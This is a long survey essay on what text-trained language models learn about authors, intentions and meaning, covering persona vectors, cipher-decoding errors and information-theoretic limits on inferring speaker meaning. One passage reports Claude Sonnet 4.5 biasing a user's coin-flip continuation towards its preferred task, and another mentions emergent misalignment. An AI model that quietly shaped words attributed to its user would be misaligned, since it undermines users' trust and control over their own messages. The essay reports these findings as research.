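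As evidence that language models represent beliefs, Andreas cites *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which studied two text-trained transformers, BART and T5, on descriptions of simple laboratory procedures and on text adventure games. Probes recovered facts such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker to make it an empty one, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. This result is finer-grained than the sentiment unit, but the narrator's beliefs about the beakers are always true in these texts, so the study doesn't show whether the models represent those beliefs or only the situation. Testing that would require a narrator with a false belief, such as the one who believes rutabagas are sentient.

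His evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. Truthful answers rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave away any answers. The result shows that a description of the author changes the output, but it doesn't show how, because nobody looked inside the model. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap by showing that a model's activations can be used to predict whether its answer will be truthful before it generates the answer.

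### Personas in current models

These models are small or old by today's standards. More recently, researchers have mostly looked for personas, general dispositions such as cruelty or flattery, as directions in a model's activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four personas through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. They had each version continue stories about a character who "operates with intent to cause harm" in one set of prompts and is harmless in another. They then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts made its text more malicious.

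Such vectors began to work after just 0.22% of pretraining. Maliciousness reached full strength early, while humour had barely appeared by the end. Vectors taken from the base model also steered its post-trained versions. These results support both of Andreas's claims in a base model, at least for dispositions. However, the prompts describe the character explicitly, so the model did not have to infer a hidden writer from the text. A general leaning towards malice is also much less specific than Ben's intention to let Ana know about the tea.

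Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in three post-trained models and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default helpful assistant. Pushing two base models in the same direction, toward the assistant, made them complete the phrase "My job is to" more often as therapists and consultants. The base models had not been trained to be assistants, so they must have learned this contrast from people's writing.

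Evidence also suggests that a model can represent something about an author without using it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more likely than the AI texts to be AI-written. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers to a different question, whether a statement containing a negation was true. On that question, probes could identify the truth almost perfectly in every model, although several base models had failed to use this information in their answers.

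Finding a representation with a probe is not enough to establish the second claim. I would be wary of concluding more than that from Laubrock.

The models were asked about a text's author, but Andreas's claim is about how a model continues the text, and a model could match an author's style while misjudging who the author was. Simple counts of words and word sequences also separated the two kinds of text, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a gap more relevant to the second claim. Its probes could identify almost perfectly from a model's activations how authoritative a source was, even on a different set of questions. Yet on those questions, shifting the activations along the direction the probes had found had almost no effect on which source the model followed.

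### Intentions that leave no trace

The mathematics also implies that a model need not infer everything about a writer to predict text as well as possible. Riechers and colleagues put two openings of a text in the same "predictive state" if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. An ideal predictor only has to track which state the text is in. If two writers with different intentions would continue a text in the same ways with the same probabilities, training does not reward a model for distinguishing them. It therefore does not reward a model for inferring Ben's private hope that tea will keep Ana quiet, unless he later writes something that reveals it.

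An author's intention can help a model predict later text even when it doesn't affect the next token. After "The kettle is hot", a full stop may be equally likely in a warning and in an offer, but "Milk?" is much more likely to follow the offer. A model that treated the two alike would predict the full stop just as well, but would predict the text after it less accurately.

Ordinary training also discards some available evidence about authors, because it treats each document separately even when the same person wrote many of them. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) found that including an author's earlier writing when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model improved its performance on specific tasks.

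A model also can't determine from a trace alone what left it, as the imaginary world with the same corpus as ours showed. This is compatible with Andreas's claims, because they concern how an internal state relates to text, and that relation is the same in both worlds. But he warns that systems learning hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones, partly because more than one set can fit the same data.

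### Modelling an author and being one

Andreas does not think that a model of authors is itself an author. He says his toy network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He attributes beliefs only to the individual authors it models.

The order of events differs too. Ben wants Ana to have tea, and then he speaks. When a program generates text with a base model, nothing determines what the writer wants before the first token is drawn. Each token adds evidence about the writer, and later tokens have to fit that evidence. If "sentient" is drawn after "rutabagas are", the implied writer becomes someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient. A base model that produces "The kettle is hot" may be modelling someone with a reason to say so, but a random draw can determine who that person is.

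In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extend the distinction to chatbots. On their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that beliefs and goals should be attributed to the Assistant, much as they would be to a character in a novel, and not to the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this account. A single direction in a model's activations, found while the model was acting as the Assistant, could also change which tasks it chose under each of six personas. On open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

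Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this view less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the base model typically gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences affected how the coin landed, even though the user was the one speaking. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains such behaviour. The result at least suggests that post-training can let one character's aims influence text that someone else is supposed to be writing, which makes the model less neutral as a model of many authors.

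### The errors this view predicts

If a model infers its author as it goes, the inferred author can change partway through the text. Andreas gives an example from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that had already been through post-training. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then two sentences later remembers that she always made it for them as a child. Each sentence is plausible alone, but a person with a consistent memory wouldn't write both.

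The encyclopedia shows how this can happen even when the model predicts correctly. After a single A proposition, the author may still be an A-type or an O-type, and one time in six the next proposition comes from B. If it does, the author can only be an O-type, and the rest of the article may contradict itself. More training would not remove these articles, since a third of the authors were incoherent. A user who wanted an A-type would have to supply enough context to rule out the others.

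The latest message in a conversation can have the same effect. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations with three post-trained models and measured how far each model's activations moved from those of the default assistant. Coding and editing kept them close, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The most recent user message was a fairly good predictor of the position of the next reply's activations (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but a poor predictor of the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position.

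Marks and colleagues suggest a similar cause for a stranger error. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said that it was true. They guess that the model had learned that the Assistant answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, but also that it is knowledgeable. They suggest a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly in unrelated ways.

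Such explanations are easy to produce. When a model makes a mistake that no plausible author would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues put it down to the limits of the network doing the simulating. They may well be right, but a view that attributes human-looking errors to the character and all other errors to the network is hard to disprove. A better test is to measure the inferred author first and then see whether it predicts the error. Lu and colleagues did this for harmful replies. They found a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 between distance from the default assistant in one turn and the rate of harmful replies in the next, so the measure accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation.

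## The view that prediction teaches the form of language better than its use

A chatbot that says 9.11 is greater than 9.9 makes a mistake that hardly any human author would. The third view attributes such errors to what training on text rewards. Almost every sentence in the corpus follows the rules of a language, so a model that predicts text practices those rules constantly. It practices arithmetic or tact only where they help it predict the next token, and it can often predict that token from familiar phrases instead.

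### Knowing a language and using it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns formal competence. English speakers know, for example, that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong even though "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. They use functional competence to mean the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes abilities that are not specific to language, such as formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and keeping track of a situation as it develops. A listener needs formal competence to understand "The kettle is hot" as a statement about the kettle's temperature, and functional competence to understand it as an offer of tea.

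The distinction between form and use comes from research on the human brain. In brain scans, a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or reason about what someone else is thinking. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, may still be able to play chess and handle complicated social situations.

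This is good evidence that adults can think without language, but weaker evidence about how people learn to think. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use separate mechanisms in adults even if they did not develop separately. Children might learn much of their reasoning through language. Mahowald and colleagues allow for something similar in models. They say people put so much of their knowledge into words that a model trained on text picks up many non-linguistic abilities, but they leave open how far this can go.

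They claim that models acquire formal competence in English from word prediction alone. This competence appeared at about the scale of GPT-2 and BERT and then levelled off near human performance. Functional competence was patchier, improved less consistently with scale, and often depended on fine-tuning or external tools. Chatbots now reason much better than they did then, but developers have also trained them on reasoning tasks, so the improvement doesn't refute the claim.

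*Large Language Models: The Need for Nuance in Current Debates* (2023) describes Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning as a similar opposition. But Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings, and how they combine into sentence meanings, as formal competence, whereas Bender and Koller hold that text cannot teach even this conventional meaning. Someone can therefore agree with Mahowald and colleagues that prediction is a poor way to learn how to use language and still think that the octopus could learn what English sentences mean.

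### How much grammar models learn

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no statistical model could tell the grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred in English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that a sentence's probability is a bad measure of whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, a base model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical string is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer.

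Researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to strings that differ in a single respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. In one set of such tests, GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and in 79% of cases when it was singular. People produced the right form 85% of the time.

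A model could do well on these tests by remembering phrases. To rule this out, Ahuja and colleagues, whose work Futrell and Mahowald cite, trained models on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb, so a rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would have fitted the text perfectly. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", so they had learned something closer to the real rule than to the nearest-noun rule.

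Futrell and Mahowald use this evidence against two extreme positions. One is that we can learn nothing about human language from language models. Some critics compare the models to Ptolemy's epicycles, circles upon circles that could fit the path of any planet, so a good fit didn't help explain why planets move. A neural network can also fit almost any pattern. Futrell and Mahowald reply that such flexible networks still tend to learn simple patterns, and often generalise better than more restricted ones. I think this undermines the argument that a learner must have the rules of grammar built in. It doesn't show that children learn the way networks do, and Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the models need orders of magnitude more text than a child hears. The difference has narrowed for at least one test. Mahowald and colleagues report that a model trained on roughly as much language as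 a child hears scored 86% on a broad grammar test, compared with 89% for people.

Futrell and Mahowald reject the opposite extreme, that models have made linguistic theory obsolete. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined aliens that could predict people's movements atom by atom but had no notion of what people want. The aliens could predict that someone will walk to a coffee shop, but would miss the useful generalisation that the person wants coffee. Similarly, a description of every connection in a network would leave out the notion of a grammatical subject, which explains much of the network's behaviour in a few words.

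A model can learn how to arrange words without learning what the arrangement implies. Mahowald and colleagues illustrate this difference between formal and functional competence with "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models are sensitive to the form of this construction, but could have trouble inferring that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related error in seven open-weight models. Someone who was running ran, but someone who was building a house may never have built one. Most of the models did badly on cases like the house, even when the text said that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on. They did well on interrupted activities such as running. A model that always concluded that the action had happened would get the same results, so the high scores on activities are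 not much evidence that the models understood the verbs.

People also use what they know about the world to decide which words in a sentence go together. In "the owner of the dog that was barking", they assume that the dog was barking. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested similar ambiguities in Turkish. Plausibility strongly affected people's readings, but a Turkish version of GPT-2 chose the equivalent of "owner" 30% of the time whether or not that reading was plausible. This fits the third view, though the test had only 20 sentences per condition and the model is small. The much newer Qwen3 chose that reading in 7 of 10 cases where it was plausible and 9 of 10 where it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

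The way researchers test a model also affects what they find. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) studied focus, the emphasis that makes "Ben only offered *tea*" differ from "Ben only *offered* tea". When the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to strings, every model did better than chance. When they asked the models to choose between two options, the smaller ones did poorly, and yes-or-no questions gave results near chance. A model may therefore have learned more about a language than its answers to direct questions show. If so, it still fails to use that knowledge when answering, as the third view predicts.

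### Deriving errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) work out what errors to expect from next-token prediction (autoregression) before testing for them. They compare this to a method in biology, where knowing what problem an animal had to solve helps predict what it will be good at. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, has a better spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends less on hidden seeds.

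Their main example is the shift cipher, in which the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the original message was a likely thing to write. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why it might matter to a language model anyway:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

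The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the code, and the second measures how probable the message is as text. For a model with perfect knowledge of the cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. For a model with imperfect knowledge, the first factor is small but above zero for some wrong messages. A wrong message that is much more probable as text can then get a higher overall probability than the right one.

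One of their test messages was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", with a shift of 13, which turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Suppose a model has learned the cipher fairly well, so that it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word was "owl" and only 0.01 if it was "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. The odds in favour of "own" are then 1,000 × 0.01 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1. If the model's chance of confusing the two words fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation.

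GPT-4 did answer "own". In another sentence it replaced "otters" with "others". Across a set of messages altered in this way, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the likely word more often than the correct one. In a broader test, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty, because they had seen more examples of the common ones. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting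 letters can also decode a shift of 2, so GPT-4 cannot have been relying on a general method. Frequency does not fully explain the results, though, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues checked, yet GPT-4 did worse with it than with 1 or 3.

The rare shifts also produced stranger mistakes. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's wrong answers usually differed from the right ones by a few letters. With a shift of 10, it often wrote well-known sayings instead, and once it wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this for a model that has learned very little about a cipher, because its answer then depends almost entirely on how probable each possible message is.

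The same pattern appeared in sorting. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which are about equally common, so reversal itself was not the difficulty. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had a weaker effect. When encoding sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, GPT-4 got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones. They had expected this, since an unusual input matters only when the task requires training on that particular input.

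These experiments are indirect evidence about text prediction, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training. McCoy and colleagues set this aside, assuming that the much longer pretraining had shaped the models more. In the 2024 journal version of *Embers of Autoregression*, they reported the same effects in a larger set of models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. A tired proofreader might also read "owl" as "own", so this kind of error is not unique to language models. The failure on a shift of 2 is stronger evidence, because it is hard to imagine a person making that mistake.

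### The same tasks after training on reasoning

OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested an early version, o1-preview, on some of the tasks used in 2023. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones. Both figures were higher than GPT-4's, but the difference between them was still large.

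The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tasks, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, often with nearly perfect scores. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it was again substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded messages were less probable, it decoded those with a shift of 13 more accurately than those with a shift of 12.

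The length of the model's reasoning was a further sign of difficulty. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. o1-preview got every answer right when asked to form words from the first letters of other words, and 99.9% right when asked to use the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

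The owl example would lead us to expect roughly this improvement. A model that knows a cipher better is less likely to replace the correct word with a more likely one, but it can still make this mistake if the message is improbable enough. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias towards likely text may act while the model writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning and prefers the one with the more plausible answer. They also suggest letting the model run a program, since a few lines of Python can decode "owl" correctly however improbable the word is in its sentence.

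Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on a newer reasoning model. The closest later evidence is in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), which included the Atbash cipher. Atbash replaces A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. The reasoning model o4-mini handled it much better than GPT-4o, which again suggests that training on reasoning reduces a model's dependence on familiar tasks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained to reason at length, did better still, and most models scored close to zero on more complicated ciphers. Current systems are far more capable than any of these, so the old scores are a poor guide to how often they would fail, but the tests are still useful for finding tasks where they might.

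### Readers, brains and better predictors

Readers slow down at words they do not expect. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal, which is also a language model's loss on that word. The theory predicts that readers will spend longer on "hot" where it is less probable. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's surprisals with how long people's eyes rest on each word.

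The probabilities that matter are the reader's, which a model can only estimate. This is probably why larger models can fit reading times worse than smaller ones. A large model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may easily predict a rare surname or a phrase from an obscure manual that would slow a person down. Surprisal is also not always the best predictor of reading that a model provides. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a critique of the theory, cites a finding that the activations in a model's early layers predicted early measures of reading better than surprisal did in two sets of English data.

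Models also resemble the brain in some respects. Mahowald and colleagues describe studies in which researchers used a model's activations to predict how the brain's language network would respond to new sentences. Such a correlation does not show whether the resemblance is related to how well a model handles language.

Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested that in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by training models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. They compared these with closely matched models that predicted brain activity well. On more than 200 tasks in semantics, syntax, discourse, reasoning and morphology, the models that predicted brain activity poorly did substantially worse. If the two groups were equally good at predicting text, then predicting text well does not guarantee that a model has learned everything these tasks require. But resemblance to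 brain activity may not itself be what helps, since training a model to mispredict brain activity may damage something else that the tasks depend on.

Neither a mismatch nor a close match with human readers shows how well a model would communicate. An editor who has read thousands of manuals would also find their phrases more predictable than most people do, and could still take a hint. Ana might spend the same time on the word "hot" whether she took Ben's sentence as an offer or as a warning, so her reading time would not show which she understood. If Mahowald and colleagues are right that the brain's language network does not respond when people reason about each other's thoughts, a model could match that network's activity perfectly and still fail to infer why Ben mentioned the kettle.

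## How much of what a speaker means is in the words

Someone who reads only "The kettle is hot" cannot tell why Ben said it, however good their English is. Cheng and Cotterell have tried to calculate how often a reader who made the best possible use of a single utterance could identify what the speaker intended. Their answer applies to people and to language models, whatever a model's size or training.

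### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

In one model of communication, the context, C, influences the speaker's intended meaning, M. The speaker then chooses an utterance, U, that suits both M and C. A listener who shares the context can infer M from U and C, while someone who reads the sentence without its context has only U.

Entropy measures how uncertain the reader is. It uses the same logarithm as a language model's loss. A meaning with probability p(m) contributes −log₂ p(m) bits, and the entropy is the average over all possible meanings:

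H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

Suppose people only ever say "The kettle is hot", and say it equally often for four purposes: to offer tea, to warn a child, to complain that somebody left the kettle on, and to report that a repair has worked. Each purpose has a probability of 1/4, and −log₂(1/4) is 2, so the entropy of the purpose is 2 bits. If 97% of speakers were offering tea and 1% had each of the other purposes, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits.

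The conditional entropy H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about M that remains once the reader knows the utterance U. The mutual information, I(M; U) = H(M) − H(M | U), is the amount by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about M. In the kettle example the utterance is always the same, so reading it reveals nothing about the speaker's purpose. H(M | U) is still 2 bits, and I(M; U) is zero.

Cheng and Cotterell split the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

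H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener in the room. The second is how much the context reduces uncertainty for someone who already knows the words. If each of the four purposes belongs to a different situation, a listener who can see the kitchen has no doubt about what Ben means, and the equation becomes 2 = 0 + 2. If a guest asked for tea just as a toddler reached for the handle, Ben might be responding to either, and the first term would be above zero. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this term is generally small, because people usually understand each other.

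### From uncertainty to a ceiling

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let p be the probability that the reader guesses the meaning correctly, and |M| the number of possible meanings. To find out what the speaker meant, we could first ask whether the reader's guess is right. The answer is worth H₂(p) bits, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If the guess is wrong, we still have to choose among the other |M| − 1 meanings, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. These steps must cover all of the uncertainty, so:

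H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1)

Rearranging this and splitting the uncertainty as before gives Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Because p is on both sides, they find its highest possible value numerically. With four equally likely meanings, the right-hand side of Fano's inequality must be at least 2 bits. At p = 1/4, it is 0.81 + 0.75 × 1.58, which is exactly 2 with unrounded numbers. Every other value of p gives less, so the best possible accuracy is 1/4.

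This holds however the sentence is represented, even by the activations of a perfect model trained on unlimited text. Ana would do no better if she had Ben's sentence in writing.

The ceiling can also be much higher than the best achievable accuracy. Suppose a reader can rule out two of the four meanings and finds the other two equally likely. The best possible accuracy is 1/2, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.81, because it depends only on the number of bits of uncertainty and the number of meanings on the list.

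Some meanings, such as colours, vary continuously, so nobody can be expected to match them exactly. In the second theorem, a guess is correct if it is within a distance ε of the intended meaning. To prove it, Cheng and Cotterell place reference points at least 2ε apart throughout the space of meanings and treat the reader's task as naming the one nearest to the intended meaning. They argue that any guess within ε of the meaning must have the same nearest reference point.

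This is true when the intended meaning is itself a reference point, but it can fail when the meaning lies between reference points. For example, suppose four reference points are the corners of a square with sides of length 2ε. Speakers' meanings are all very close to the centre, and each corner is the nearest equally often. If every speaker uses the same word, a reader can name the nearest corner only a quarter of the time, but can always get within ε of the meaning by guessing the centre. The theorem would cap accuracy at 1/4 when the actual accuracy is 1, so it needs a further condition. The first theorem does not have this problem.

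### Tests on artificial languages, pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested both theorems on artificial languages in which the utterance and context together always revealed the meaning. In one family of languages, ten utterances each named one of ten meanings, and five others revealed nothing about the meaning without the context. As speakers used the ten clear utterances more often, the ceiling rose, and so did the accuracy of a small network trained to guess the meaning. The network never exceeded the ceiling, but the first theorem rules that out for these languages, so the result checks the calculation and is not evidence about human language.

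For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three were trained on text alone (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). The other three were also trained on images, and two of those were instruction-tuned. All six received only the utterance. Cheng and Cotterell then trained a small decoder to predict the intended meaning from each model's activations, and reported the best result from any layer.

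The first task was to identify missing pronouns in Mandarin. A Mandarin speaker can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and leave the listener to infer the "you". The data came from 904,996 television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. A baseline that copies the pronoun if present and otherwise guesses "I" had an accuracy of 0.85. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling as 0.93 in their figure and 0.94 in their text. No model exceeded it, and none did much better than the baseline.

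The true ceiling for the models may be higher than this one. Cheng and Cotterell calculated the ceiling from 13 possible utterances, the 12 pronouns and the gap left by a dropped one. But the models read the whole sentence, and the rest of it can only reduce the uncertainty. "Have chewing gum?", for example, is more likely to be about "you" than "it". If "I" is also the pronoun that speakers drop most often, a reader who sees only the pronoun or the gap can do no better than the baseline, so the calculated ceiling is 8 or 9 percentage points too high for that reader.

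The comparison with the baseline suggests that the rest of a short subtitle reveals little about whom the speaker means, which is how Cheng and Cotterell interpret it. The models may also have missed clues that a larger model might find.

The second task used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red", and the listener clicks the chip they think the speaker means. Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The models received the description without the chips, and the decoder had to locate the colour in a three-dimensional space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1. With ε set to 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and all the models were below it.

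That ceiling depends on the second theorem, so it is not a proven limit. It also depends on an estimate of how much uncertainty the descriptions leave, which Cheng and Cotterell took from the loss of a classifier trained on the models' activations. A better classifier might have given a higher ceiling. The game still shows what context contributes. "Darkish red" covers a range of colours, but it was enough for the listener because only one of the three chips was anywhere near that range.

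### What the surrounding text adds

The theorems concern a single utterance without its context, and Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context. In the Mandarin test, the missing context therefore included the previous subtitle, even though it was text and might have shown who the speaker was talking to. A model given a whole script would have that subtitle.

To see what difference this makes, divide the context C into the surrounding text T and the rest of the situation S. The rules of mutual information then give:

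I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; S | U, T)

A model that reads the whole document lacks only the second part. If the line before "The kettle is hot" is "Is there any tea?", and people ask this only when they want tea, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to zero and the ceiling rises to 1. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a model could recover what an author intended from a long document. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work.

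They conclude that text-only systems learn "provably impoverished" representations of intended meaning. The proof supports this for isolated utterances, but it gives no reason to attribute the limit to text-only training. A person with experience of the physical world would face the same limit, and so did the three models that had trained on images. The proof also allows the decoder to learn from examples labelled with the speaker's true meaning, which Bender and Koller would not. A base model has no such labels, so it could fall well short of the limit that a decoder with labels could reach.

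The second part is smaller when writers describe the situation, as novelists do. Writers may also use the surrounding text to clarify ambiguous words. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) found that words with more possible meanings tend to occur where the surrounding words are more informative. The study is about the meanings of words, not the intentions of speakers, but it is a reason not to assume that an expression is as ambiguous to a reader as it is in isolation. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that when models do infer what speakers mean, it may be because the wording reveals a lot about the meaning.

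### Expressions that change their value

Surrounding text helps a learner only if the learner can work out how that text affects what an expression stands for. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that this is impossible in some artificial languages. They studied denotation, which is what an expression stands for or evaluates to, whereas Cheng and Cotterell study what a speaker intends. The 2021 proof also concerns what an algorithm can be certain of learning, not how often its guesses will be right.

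Their learner has an advantage over a language model because it can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get the correct answer. These questions are an idealised version of the unit tests that Bender and Koller discussed, and of true statements in ordinary text, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". After a finite number of questions, the learner must be able to represent each expression in a way that shows which other expressions have the same value in each context.

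The learner can do this if expressions never change their value, as in arithmetic, where "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one with the same value, and records that string's position. Two expressions then have the same value exactly when their recorded positions match. Merrill and colleagues extend this result to other relations between expressions, such as entailment.

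It breaks down for a set of very short Python programs. Each program contains a number n and a function, `leq()`, that checks whether n is less than a secret number m, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it tries several values of n, the largest being 1,000, and the two expressions match every time. Then m could be infinite, in which case they will always match, or it could be 1,001, in which case they will differ once n reaches 1,001. The learner can try larger numbers, but it has to stop somewhere, and m could still be either infinite or a finite number larger than any it has tried.

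This is a strict standard. If the learner knew that m was finite, it could count upwards until the answer changed. If n could not exceed some fixed limit, it could find what it needed with a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. Nobody could do better at the original task without being told m, so the result does not show a weakness specific to language models. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn in this way than code, though they do not claim to have proved anything about English.

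In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model similar to a small GPT-2 only to predict strings that equated two logical expressions with the same truth value, such as "(T∧F)=(F∨F)". A probe could then tell from the model's activations whether two new expressions had the same value, with an accuracy of 98.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on the rest of the expression, the accuracy was 79.9%. Dependence on context made the values harder to learn, but the model still learned a good deal about them.

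The choice of training text also had a large effect. The 98.8% accuracy came from training on a corpus that included strings equating an expression with itself. Without them, accuracy on the original language was no better than chance. The model needed text that showed how "=" works, but people writing for each other would rarely state that something equals itself.

### What writers leave out

People who follow Grice's maxim of quantity seldom write down what their readers already know. This produces reporting bias, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes as the discrepancy between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. In the classic example, from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe".

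The bias can mislead a learner that relies on counting. Suppose that 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green. Writers mention the colour of one yellow banana in 1,000, because everyone expects it, but they mention the colour of one green banana in 50. Out of 10,000 bananas, 9 will appear in the text as "yellow banana" and 20 as "green banana". A model that relied only on these counts would estimate that 69% of bananas are green.

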